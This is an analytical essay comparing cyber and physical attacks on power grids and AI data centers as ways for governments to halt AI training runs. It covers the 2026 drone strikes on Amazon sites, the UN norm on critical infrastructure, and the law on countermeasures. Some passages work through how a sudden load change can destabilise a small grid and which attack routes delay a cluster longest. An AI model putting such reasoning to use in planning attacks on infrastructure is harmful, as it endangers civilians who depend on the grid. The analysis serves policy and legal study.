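Microsoft's Atlanta site can draw 636 megawatts. If a site drawing that much suddenly shut down and *H* were four seconds, the frequency on a grid with 300,000 megawatts of running generators would rise by about 0.016 hertz per second, which automatic controls can easily correct. On a grid with 6,000 megawatts, it would rise by 0.8 hertz per second. Without any correction, the smaller grid would reach about 61.8 hertz in a little over two seconds, and some generators may disconnect at that frequency to prevent damage. If too many disconnected, the surplus would become a shortage and other customers could lose power.

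The data center would affect the grid in the same way whether an attacker cut its line or its own controls switched it to backup power, as data center controls did in Virginia in 2024 and 2026.

Reconnecting a large load is riskier while operators are still rebuilding a collapsed grid. If a 100-megawatt cluster reconnected all at once to an isolated section with 500 megawatts of running generators, the same formula gives a fall in frequency of 1.5 hertz per second. American grids start disconnecting customers automatically at about 59.5 hertz, and the isolated section would reach that level in a third of a second. Homes also draw more power than usual after a long blackout, because heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners all start together.

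Operators can avoid this by keeping data centers on their generators until the grid has recovered and then reconnecting them in steps. A data center running out of diesel would have to wait longer for grid power, and one without backup power would stay offline until the operators had enough capacity to supply it.

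## Attacking the cluster instead of the grid

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Almost eight months later, Amazon still hadn't restored its cloud services in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). By comparison, the longest power outage that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 ended within six hours.

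Hitting the building seems far more effective than cutting its power, judging by the length of the outage. But these were cloud sites that nobody has publicly identified as training clusters, and most of their customers kept operating elsewhere.

### What the drones damaged

Amazon groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three zones with separate power, cooling and network connections, so it can survive losing one. The first UAE zone lost power at about 4 p.m. local time on 1 March, and Amazon's main storage service kept working normally. A second zone failed on the morning of 2 March, and customers then had trouble storing and retrieving data throughout the region, according to the Amazon updates copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). They also couldn't start new virtual machines or reliably use databases. Bahrain lost one zone the same morning, although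 most press reports date all three strikes to 1 March.

Amazon first described the incident as "a localized power issue". It later confirmed that drones had caused structural damage and "disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure", according to the statement in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Firefighting also caused water damage.

So the direct route can also stop computers by cutting off their electricity. Unlike in a grid attack, the damage is inside the site, so batteries and generators may be unable to power the computers. If they can't, *B* in the formula for the delay is zero, however much diesel the site has stored.

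### From "multiple hours" to half a year

Early on 2 March, Amazon thought recovery was "multiple hours away". Later that day it expected recovery to take at least a day, and on 30 April it expected several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that the company's status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE that week.

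On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, one of which had been operating normally in early March. Amazon gave no date for full recovery in either country and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

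These months don't measure repair time alone, because the war continued around the sites. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Amazon said the damage exceeded what its services were "designed to withstand", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The company may also have hesitated to install expensive new equipment where another drone could hit it. It might have rebuilt faster in a country at peace.

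Customers' work was interrupted for much less time than the buildings were out of service. Amazon had urged customers to move their work elsewhere after the first strikes, and most did so before the Bahrain region went offline. An AI company could also move its training run if it found other chips.

A direct attack on a cluster would be harder to recover from than a blackout, because it can destroy the chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 graphics processors would cost $3 billion, and the company would have to wait for delivery. A company that had lost only its grid connection could bring in generators or move its chips to a site with power.

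### Banks, taxis and the US military

The strikes disrupted services far outside the data centers. Three large UAE banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, reported problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Small Wars Journal (2026) says such disruptions lasted more than 24 hours. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, describes the overall effect as limited and local compared with earlier software failures at Amazon, which caused outages worldwide.

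Losing a banking app for a day is much less dangerous than losing heat or an oxygen machine. Amazon mentioned no injuries in its updates of 2 and 3 March, but people work in these buildings, and the drones could have killed them.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack aimed to identify the role of data centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has established that the strikes affected it. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the military keeps its more sensitive work in facilities in the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

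A cluster used only for training would have no banks or taxi companies among its users. But many large AI sites probably won't stay that specialized, since the same chips can run finished models for customers.

### A data center for a power plant

In the spring of 2026, President Trump threatened to bomb Iran's power plants. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, replied in a video on 3 April that if the United States did so, Iran would retaliate against Israeli power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, and against similar companies in the region with American shareholders. He promised "complete and utter annihilation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026). The video then showed Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data center that the Emirati company G42 is building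 with OpenAI and other American partners.

Iran presented a data center as a fitting target in retaliation for an attack on a power plant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had also treated the two kinds of target as equivalent, placing them on the same rungs of their escalation ladder. A government that blacked out a rival's grid to stop an AI project might therefore have its own data centers attacked.

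In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had made a similar exchange, destroying Amazon's Bahrain data center with cruise missiles in response to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). Neither Amazon, Bahrain nor the United States has confirmed the attack, BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports. The region was already offline, so its service status couldn't be used to check whether the missiles had hit anything.

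These threats are weak evidence of a general rule. Iran had attacked Amazon's sites in March for a different stated reason, and both sides were already at war. The threats also haven't stopped construction. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, and that G42 expected to open the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by the end of 2026. But some developers' boards have become more cautious about new investments there. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, OpenAI had not yet signed a lease in September.

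Iran has also tried to get other governments to withhold resources from AI companies. In October, the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give finance, equity, land or energy to any AI or data company that helped attack Iran. If a government complied, Iran could deprive a data center of electricity without attacking anything.

### Burying the building doesn't bury the grid

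Most data centers have guards, fences and cameras, which can't stop a drone. The UAE is reconsidering its plan for a single five-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate is the first phase. Officials are considering a network of smaller sites, some underground, with air defenses and extra backup power and cooling, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its sources are anonymous, and G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

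This kind of protection is expensive and may reduce performance. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that each new site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and that splitting a cluster can slow a training run. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data center but that they are expensive. Keeping spare parts would also shorten repairs after an attack by either route.

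An underground data center still needs electricity from above ground. Spreading the chips over several sites also helps against attacks on the grid, as long as the run can continue without one of the sites.

### Four ways to halt a cluster

A cyber operation could also disable a training cluster directly, without any physical attack on the site or the grid. That makes four options, which the table compares. Entries marked (C) rest mainly on known cases, and those marked (R) rest on reasoning.

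| | Cyber, grid | Physical, grid | Cyber, cluster | Physical, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely length of halt** | Usually hours; none if backup power works (C) | Days in peacetime, weeks or months under repeated bombing; less with backup power (C) | Hours or days if operators can restore the computers; longer if hardware breaks (R) | More than six months for the building (C); perhaps weeks for a run that can move (R) |
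| **Precision** | Low: one substation cut a fifth of Kyiv's consumption in 2016 (C); high if the substation serves only the cluster (R) | Low: a fire aimed at a Berlin technology park cut off about 50,000 customers (C) | High, unless the damage spreads through shared systems (R) | High for the building, lower for the services that depend on it (C) |
| **Reversibility** | High: crews can close the breakers (C) | High for carbon filaments, low for destroyed transformers (C) | High for a shutdown, low for broken hardware (R) | Low: Amazon could not recover some data (C) |
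| **Harm to others** | Everyone on the same lines loses power (C) | Long blackouts kill people (C) | Small if the cluster only trains models (R) | Bank and payment failures (C); possible deaths among staff (R) |
| **Ease of attribution** | Ukraine blamed Russia within about a week; formal blame for the Polish attacks took over six months (C) | Easy for missiles, harder for arson (C) | Hard, especially if it looks like a fault (R) | Easy for drones and missiles (C) |
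| **Risk of retaliation** | Sanctions after the Polish attacks (C); much worse if many people die (R) | High: Iran threatened power plants and data centers in return (C) | Probably lower than for missiles (R) | High, especially on the rival's own territory (R) |

A cyberattack on the cluster looks best in this comparison, perhaps because the comparison includes no cases of one. The nearest precedent, the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, caused no blackouts. But it spread to computers in other countries, so even carefully targeted malware can escape its makers' control. An AI company can also look for intruders in its network and fix whatever they exploited, so Barnett and Scher's doubt about repeated sabotage applies fully here.

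The entries on retaliation are the least reliable. Iran was already under American and Israeli attack when it struck Amazon's data centers, so nobody can tell what the strikes would have provoked in peacetime. Russia's attacks in Poland brought sanctions, but a successful blackout might have brought a much harsher response.

### Why a government might choose the grid

A government might want to stop a training run for a day or two while negotiators finish an agreement. If the chips had no backup power, a cyberattack on the substation that serves them could do this without destroying the hardware or endangering the staff. The attacker could offer to allow power to be restored, and both governments could treat the incident as something less than war. A missile strike would stop the run for longer than the attacker needed, cause billions of dollars in damage, and possibly kill people.

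However, few targets fit this description. Many data centers have backup generators or their own power plants, and many share substations with other customers. If the rival doesn't concede during the first short outage, the attacker must choose, as NATO did in Serbia, between repeating the attack and destroying equipment. The rival also has no reason to trust that the attacker wanted only a brief interruption, because the attacker might have gained the same access to prepare for a larger blackout.

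Another reason to attack the grid is that the power lines feeding a hardened cluster, such as an underground data center, may still be exposed. But a company that can afford to put its chips underground can probably also afford backup generators.

### Why a government might choose the cluster

A government that needs a delay of many months has better reasons to attack the cluster itself. Backup generators don't protect a building from a missile, and the company can't easily replace destroyed chips. If the cluster only trains models, attacking it may also harm far fewer people than a long regional blackout, because a strike on an isolated site might endanger only the people there. A government that had already decided to use force could therefore do more harm by choosing the grid in order to appear restrained.

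But a company with enough chips at other sites could continue the project after losing a building. The attacker would then have to strike those sites too, perhaps in several countries. The attacker could hardly deny responsibility for a missile, and couldn't offer to undo the damage in return for a concession.

The Amazon strikes are also a poor guide to what would follow an attack on American or Chinese soil. Iran damaged an American company's property in two small countries that have no nuclear weapons. A state could strike an American-run cluster in the Gulf more safely than one in Texas, but the company might then move its most important training runs home.

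## The UN norm on critical infrastructure in peacetime

In 2015, the members of the United Nations agreed that states should not hack another country's critical infrastructure in ways that damage it or interrupt public services. Critical infrastructure means systems a society can't easily do without, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals. This rule is one of eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. It discourages a government from blacking out a region to stop an AI data center, and it may also cover hacking the data center itself.

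The norm is a political commitment, so breaking it is not by itself unlawful. Russia has helped write or reaffirm it three times. Each time, hackers whom governments or investigators link to Russia attacked another country's power system within a year.

### How the norm came about

The norm is paragraph 13(f) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). Experts from 20 governments, including those of Russia, China and the United States, wrote the report and finished it in June 2015. Ukraine, where hackers attacked the power grid six months later, had no expert in the group. The General Assembly endorsed all eleven of the report's norms by consensus before the end of 2015, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026).

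A second group, with experts from 25 governments, added guidance in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). It encouraged governments to review whether their own cyber operations were consistent with the norm, and warned that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure can escalate, possibly into conflict. American, Chinese and Russian experts all accepted that warning, which is a reason to doubt that any of their governments would treat the hacking of its grid as a mild step.

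A working group open to all UN members then adopted the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025). ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation in Geneva, considers the section on norms the central part of the report and notes that this section refers back to the eleven norms of 2015. The General Assembly has since replaced the temporary groups with a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. The forum makes all its decisions by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital (2026), so a single government can block a change to the norm.

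### The Global Mechanism's first year

One of the forum's early meetings ended without agreement even on a provisional agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The first full session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

Delegates spent much of the debate on norms arguing about whether to write new ones. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that the European Union, South Korea, Switzerland and the Pacific island states wanted governments to carry out the existing norms first. China proposed stronger protection for critical infrastructure, including energy. Iran said that American and Israeli cyberattacks on its infrastructure had revealed gaps in the norms. Brazil thought the forum could work on both existing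 and new norms.

Cuba called voluntary norms an intermediate step toward a binding treaty. Russia also pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is already binding and that this hadn't stopped Russia from violating it. That is a good reason not to expect too much from a treaty, but a binding rule would at least remove the argument that hacking a grid breaks only a voluntary commitment.

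South Africa and Malawi had asked for a closer look at the norms on critical infrastructure. At the end of the session, the chair scheduled the first meetings of two specialist groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. The groups will report their results to the full session in 2027, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

### What the wording leaves open

The norm applies to "ICT activity", meaning the use of information and communications technology, so it covers hacking but not missiles, drones or gunfire. Other rules govern physical attacks such as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers and Russia's bombing of Ukrainian power stations.

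The norm also covers only hacking that is "contrary to [the state's] obligations under international law". Read literally, it does little more than ask states not to do what the law already forbids. A government convinced that it had caused a blackout lawfully could say the norm didn't apply. Another paragraph of the 2015 United Nations report supports this reading, since it says the norms do not seek to prohibit action that is otherwise lawful. An early commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The 2015 GGE Report*, found little new in the norm and pointed out that the UN Charter already prohibits the use of force.

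But governments often leave the phrase out. The summary at the front of the 2015 report omits it, and so did Ukraine and the European Union when they described the norm in July 2026. In political debate, the norm seems to have become a simple request not to hack critical infrastructure. The text better supports the literal reading, but a government that relied on it would still have to explain why its blackout was lawful.

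The next words cover activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public, so an attack can fall under the norm without damaging anything. Hackers who only open circuit breakers still impair the grid, even if they promise to turn the power back on.

It is less clear whether impairment has to be intentional. If hackers shut down a training cluster directly, and the sudden loss of demand trips generators and blacks out a city, they have impaired the grid without meaning to. The norm's wording can be read to cover this case or to exclude it. An attacker who cuts the public supply to stop a data center interrupts that supply intentionally, even if the attacker regrets the effect on households.

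The phrase "services to the public" may exempt attacks on a substation that serves only a data center. Hackers who opened its breakers would cut power to one company, possibly without affecting the public. Destroying its transformer would still fall under the norm's wording on damage, which, read literally, doesn't require any loss of public service. The norm is therefore weakest against a brief, reversible power cut to a single site, which is also the kind of attack that would harm civilians least.

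### When a data center counts as critical infrastructure

According to the 2021 United Nations report, each state decides which infrastructure within its jurisdiction is critical. Its examples include energy, power generation, water, finance and telecommunications, so a public grid qualifies on almost any reading. The report doesn't name data centers, but it says that states may designate other infrastructure as critical and that leaving something off the list does not condone attacks on it.

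Governments have interpreted "critical infrastructure" broadly. The United States classifies film studios as part of its commercial facilities sector, so the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the North Korean cyberattack on Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure. By the same reasoning, an AI cluster with billions of dollars' worth of chips could presumably qualify too.

South Africa told the July session that under its law, infrastructure is critical if its operation is vital for the economy, national security, public safety and essential public services. A cloud data center that runs systems for banks and hospitals could meet this test fairly easily. A cluster used only for training is a harder case. Its government may think it vital for national security, but it serves no customers during training.

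The host government could designate the cluster as critical, but that would not fully solve this problem. A cyberattack that paused training for two days without breaking anything might still not impair a service to the public. An attack that ruined the chips would fit the norm much better.

The state where a data center stands, rather than the company that owns it, decides whether to designate the center as critical infrastructure. For an American company's cluster in the Gulf, the Gulf state would decide. A government could also designate a cluster after a rival had threatened it, and the UN reports create no body to settle a dispute about whether this was justified. The 2015 report merely encourages governments to share their views of what is critical, so an attacker might not know about the designation. Designation also places a burden on the host, because under a separate norm states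 should protect their own critical infrastructure.

| Operation | Does the norm cover it? | What the attacker might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a regional grid to stop a data center | Yes | The blackout was lawful |
| Hacking a substation that serves only the data center | Probably, if equipment is damaged; doubtful if breakers merely open | The public lost no service |
| Hacking a cloud data center that banks use | Yes, if the host state considers it critical | The host never said so |
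| Hacking a cluster used only for training | Perhaps, if the host state designates it; more clearly if hardware breaks | A training run serves no public |
| Bombing or burning either target | No | Other rules apply |

### How governments have reacted to grid attacks

Ukraine quickly blamed Russia for the December 2015 blackout. In 2020, the US Justice Department charged six officers of Sandworm, the GRU hacking unit, over operations including the attacks on Ukraine's grid, according to The Insider. The charges also covered the NotPetya malware and attacks on computers used by the 2018 Winter Olympics.

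The indictment showed that the United States was willing to publicly accuse Russian officers by name, more than four years after the first blackout. But the prosecutors accused individuals of breaking American law, so they didn't have to show that Russia had violated the norm or international law. The officers are unlikely to be tried as long as they stay in Russia.

On 13 July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed Russia's FSB for the attacks on Poland, and Poland spoke of violations of international law without naming a rule. At the UN session the following week, Romania recalled joining other EU members and allies on 13 July in condemning cyber operations by groups under Russian control.

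Ukraine went further at that session and invoked the norm on critical infrastructure directly against Russia. It said Russian cyberattacks on energy and other services were meant to increase the effect of missile and drone strikes and make civilians suffer. On the last day, Russia complained of "baseless accusations" and said its critics ignored Ukrainian attacks on Russian civilian infrastructure, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia did not claim a right to attack Ukraine's power supply in that reply.

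Venezuela's accusations against the United States are harder to assess. In 2019, President Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for a blackout that affected most of the country. According to RUSI, most experts dismissed this and blamed decaying infrastructure, in particular a fire that destroyed transmission lines from the country's main dam. If Maduro's accusation was false, it gave other governments a reason to be cautious about later claims.

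In January 2026, the American president hinted that his forces had turned off the lights in Caracas. RUSI observes that most governments don't disclose their offensive cyber operations. The United States first acknowledged one in 2016 and Britain in 2018, both against the Islamic State. The power supply of a foreign capital is a very different target, one protected by a UN norm that an American expert helped write.

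Even so, Caracas is an uncertain test of the norm. Nobody has confirmed publicly how the Americans cut the power, and if they used only gunfire or graphite bombs, the norm, which covers only hacking, didn't apply. The blackout was also part of an armed raid to capture a head of state, which raised much larger legal questions that the norm doesn't cover.

### Does the norm still restrain anyone?

The record is discouraging, because attacks followed each UN endorsement of the norms within a year. The first Ukrainian blackout came six months after the experts finished their 2015 report. The second group finished its report in May 2021, and Sandworm attacked a Ukrainian energy company in April 2022 and caused a blackout that October. The working group reaffirmed the norms in July 2025, and the attacks on Poland followed in December. Israel told the July 2026 session that states had to address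 the gap in compliance before writing new norms.

Critics who think the norm is empty could add that the known penalties have been modest. Sanctions and indictments may inconvenience hackers, but Russian operations have continued. President Trump's remark about Caracas suggests that a leader may now see political benefit in being linked to a blackout.

The case for the norm is that governments still behave as if it matters. Russia denies accusations that it attacked power grids instead of defending such attacks, and Ukraine can point to a text that Russian experts accepted. The Netherlands told the July session that the norms create mutual expectations even though they aren't binding. Vanuatu, an island state with few means of defending itself, asked other governments to apply the norms to its warning systems for natural disasters.

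Denying a cyberattack is weak evidence that a government accepts the norm, though. Even a government that doesn't accept it has good reasons to hide an attack, because admitting it could bring sanctions, expose its officers to prosecution and help the victim find the intruders. The small number of known blackouts caused by hacking is also weak evidence. It may reflect restraint, but such attacks are also difficult and could provoke retaliation.

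The norm probably makes the political consequences of a grid attack somewhat worse for the attacker, because the victim's allies have already agreed that such attacks are unacceptable. But those consequences have not been enough to stop Russia, and a government that believed a rival's AI project threatened its survival would have a much stronger motive to accept them.

If such a government offered to restore the power in exchange for an end to training, it could no longer deny causing the blackout and would have to defend it. Its best argument under the norm would rely on the phrase about international obligations, so it would need to show that cutting off the power was lawful.

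## Sovereignty, force and countermeasures: the peacetime law

A government that cut off part of another country's electricity in peacetime to stop an AI project would probably break international law. Its best defense would be that the other country had broken a treaty first. Even then, it could justify a 12-hour shutdown of one training cluster more easily than a 12-hour blackout of the surrounding region.

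No treaty now forbids training powerful AI models, so nobody can use this defense yet. It would matter if governments agreed on a moratorium like the one Yudkowsky called for and one of them broke it.

### Sovereignty

Each state has authority over its own territory, and sending soldiers or drones to wreck a substation or data center there without its consent clearly violates that authority. Governments disagree about whether hacking the facility does too, because nobody has to cross the border.

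France said in 2019 that a cyber operation may breach its sovereignty if it penetrates French systems or has effects on French territory. The African Union went further in 2024 and called unauthorized access itself unlawful. Under either view, any loss of function can be a breach, whether it affects a city or one company's chips. Germany excludes interruptions below a certain level of impact, so a brief halt at one company is harder to classify than a regional blackout. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. The United States has said only that hacking can sometimes be unlawful even when it falls short of force or intervention.

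CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes a hack that cuts power to tens of thousands of households, many of them for days, without damaging anything. It calls the question of whether this violates sovereignty controversial. Some lawyers would find a violation because the government had to send emergency crews and generators, and so lost some of its freedom to run its own affairs. This argument is weaker for a training cluster that stops for 12 hours, because that needs no emergency response.

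Some governments would find it awkward to defend either attack. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) describes Russia and China as advocates of strict national control over digital infrastructure. Either government would contradict itself if it claimed that hacking an American data center did not violate American sovereignty.

### Intervention

Britain does accept the older rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other may decide freely. In CCDCOE's analysis, the purpose of the operation matters, and a failed attempt also counts. If a government caused a blackout or hacked the cluster, then offered to end the disruption if the host state stopped training, the offer would be proof of coercion.

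Without a treaty, a state may decide freely whether to allow AI training, so either attack would probably be unlawful intervention. A state that has agreed to a ban has given up part of that freedom, so pressure to honor the ban might not be intervention, though the hacking could still breach the state's sovereignty.

A secret attack is harder to classify as coercion. If the host government thinks that a machine broke, nobody has pressured it to decide anything. But some lawyers also count depriving a government of control over a decision as coercion, and secretly disabling a cluster would do that.

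### When a blackout counts as force

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. Lawyers usually judge a cyberattack by its scale and effects, so a wide blackout is more serious than disabling one private cluster. CCDCOE still doubts that the blackout in its scenario would be a use of force, because it caused no physical damage or injury. A blackout that foreseeably killed hospital patients would be a stronger case. An attack that ruined a cluster's chips would be too, since many lawyers regard Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, as a use of force.

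Under the usual view, a state may respond with force only to an "armed attack", meaning a particularly grave use of force. The US Defense Department takes the minority view that any illegal use of force is enough, so it might claim a right to respond to a blackout with force when most other governments would not. The response must also be necessary to stop the attack. That would be hard to show after a 12-hour blackout, because the power would probably be back before anyone knew who had cut it.

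### The conditions for a countermeasure

The main guide to countermeasures is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Governments never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Article 22 excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is a valid countermeasure, and articles 49 to 54 deal with the conditions.

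Suppose two governments have signed a treaty that bans very large training runs, and one breaks it by allowing such a run on a 100-megawatt cluster. The other responds with a hack that damages no equipment but, for 12 hours, either blacks out a region of two million people or shuts down only the cluster. No international court is known to have judged such a case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the articles.

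| Condition | Regional blackout | Shutdown of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The other state has already broken the law (49) | Met, if the evidence is good | Met, if the evidence is good |
| The measure targets only that state (49) | Doubtful if the grid crosses a border | Usually met |
| Demand, notice and offer to negotiate (52) | Possible, but the data center can prepare | Possible, but the company can look for the intruders |
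| Proportionality (51) | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Reversible as far as possible (49) | Met for the breakers, not for any deaths | Met, if the chips and checkpoints survive |
| No use of force (50) | Uncertain | Probably met |
| No breach of fundamental human rights (50) | Doubtful | Met, if the cluster only trains models |

Under article 53, the attacker must also stop as soon as the other state complies. Hackers who had disabled the substations' remote-control devices, as in Ukraine in 2015, might be unable to turn the power back on.

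### The breach has to come first

A government can't take a countermeasure against a breach it merely expects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, so its supporters couldn't rely on countermeasures unless a treaty banned some early step, such as starting a training run above a certain size.

This condition also makes it hard to prepare a countermeasure lawfully. Hackers were inside Ukrainian companies' networks for months before they cut the power. One government, whose position CCDCOE reproduces, holds that the law of state responsibility can't justify planting "logic bombs" in another state's networks before that state has done anything wrong. A government that wanted to be ready to act when another state violates its obligations would have to break in earlier and find some other justification for doing so. The same problem arises whether the target is a utility or an AI company.

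A government that takes countermeasures on a mistaken belief does so at its own risk, according to the International Law Commission. If there was no breach, the countermeasure is itself unlawful. The standard of proof is unsettled, but courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", as CCDCOE notes. Satellite images of a huge data center wouldn't meet that standard, because they can't show which model the chips are training.

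A countermeasure must also aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. A government that secretly sabotaged a training run and never explained why would have trouble showing that this was its aim.

### The trouble with giving notice

Before acting, the injured state must demand compliance from the other state, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases, such as freezing assets before the other state can withdraw them, the articles let it skip the announcement and the offer, but not the demand. Britain does not accept that a state must always give notice before a covert cyber operation.

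Notice would weaken both attacks, because the company could save a checkpoint, fill its diesel tanks and search its network, and the utility could change its passwords. Before a blackout, hospitals could also test their generators, and people who use oxygen machines could go somewhere with backup power. Notice would therefore make a blackout less deadly, but also less likely to stop the training.

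A government could plead urgency if a dangerous training run was about to finish. If the run still had two months to go, the government would find it harder to explain why it couldn't give the other state a day's notice.

### Proportionality and human rights

A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. In a 1978 case, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was more severe, but the tribunal accepted it because the dispute involved an important principle of aviation policy.

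A government enforcing an AI treaty could similarly argue that it has the right to respond strongly even if the breach hasn't harmed it yet, because the treaty protects its people against a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument for shutting down the cluster, but a weaker one for the blackout, which harms many people who had nothing to do with the breach.

In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected a countermeasure as disproportionate. Hungary had broken a treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river in response. The court ruled against the diversion because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource, so it considered the kind of right Hungary lost as well as the amount of damage. This reasoning is relevant to blackouts, which also deprive people of something they can't easily do without.

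A 12-hour blackout wouldn't delay a cluster with 48 hours of backup fuel. It would delay a cluster without backup power by about a day, including the restart, but the attacker could cause roughly the same delay by shutting down the cluster alone. At the death rate estimated for Spain's 2025 blackout, a blackout of similar length would kill about seven people in a region of two million.

Deaths also matter for the requirement that countermeasures be reversible. The International Law Commission accepts that some effects can't be undone, but says that a state with several effective options should choose one that lets it resume its obligations afterward. A state that can shut down the cluster without a blackout has such an option.

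Countermeasures can't excuse breaches of fundamental human rights either. The commentary to the articles cites a UN committee's distinction between pressuring a country's leaders and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people. Leaders are usually the last to lose electricity, as Griffith found in Iraq. An attacker could argue that its human rights treaties don't protect people in another country whom it doesn't control. Governments disagree about this, so the human rights condition is probably less of an obstacle to a blackout than proportionality.

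### Neighbors on the same grid

A countermeasure against one state may incidentally affect others, but it doesn't excuse breaking an obligation to them. If a government suspends a trade agreement with the targeted state and a company from a third state goes bankrupt as a result, the company's home state can't complain unless the suspension also broke an obligation to that home state.

This matters because a blackout can cross borders, as it did when the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed together in April 2025. If a state with a complaint against Spain had caused that blackout, it could not have justified the harm to Portugal as a countermeasure. Portugal would still have to identify a rule that the attacker had broken. That would be easy on the French view of sovereignty, but on the British view Portugal might have to show intervention or force, and an unintended blackout there would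 hardly be an attempt to coerce it.

Shutting down a cluster carries less of this risk, though the cluster may belong to a foreign company. An American company that lost computing time in the UAE would be in much the same position as the bankrupt trader, unless the attacker had promised the United States that it would protect such companies.

### When a company breaks the ban

Private companies do most large-scale AI training. A state is normally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. A government that merely welcomes a company's success probably hasn't done any of these.

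A treaty can close this gap by requiring each state to prevent banned training on its territory. A government that fails to stop a company would then itself be in breach, because the articles count omissions as well as actions. If the treaty only prohibited states from training such models, they could still dispute their responsibility for training at private data centers.

Without such a clause, an attacker might rely on due diligence, a state's general duty not to let others use its territory to harm another state's rights. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* treats this duty as binding in cyberspace, but notes that Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described it as voluntary. The duty also fits AI training poorly, since a model still in training may not have harmed anyone yet.

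### Which governments may respond

Only an "injured" state has a clear right to take countermeasures. If fifty states sign an AI treaty and one breaks it, it isn't obvious which of the others are injured. The best argument that all of them are comes from article 42, under which a breach injures all the other parties if it radically changes their position with respect to continuing to perform the obligation. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, which each party obeys because the others do. An AI moratorium seems similar, because a state that stops training while a rival continues may fall behind.

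If that argument fails, the law is unclear. The International Law Commission found cases in which states had acted without being directly injured. For example, European countries banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 over Kosovo, and the United States suspended South African landing rights in 1986 over apartheid. The Commission thought these cases too few to establish a right, so article 54 leaves the question open. The cases also involved trade, money and flights, which are very different from switching off a region's power.

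Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states should be able to help each other with cyber countermeasures, and France rejected the idea the same year. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?*, place New Zealand between the two positions. Schack (2023), in *Collective Countermeasures Upon Request*, finds that recent government statements lean toward allowing at least some collective countermeasures. But Delerue counts only six countries that clearly support them in some form (Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland), and none of these is a leading AI power.

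*Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* concludes that uninjured states still may not take countermeasures but may help an injured state take its own if their help doesn't break another rule. A small treaty member could therefore ask a more capable ally for technical assistance.

An AI treaty could settle much of this in advance. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, need its permission before they retaliate under its agreements. The AI treaty could require similar permission, specify the shutdown of a cluster as the penalty, and rule out attacks on public power supplies.

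### A state that has signed nothing

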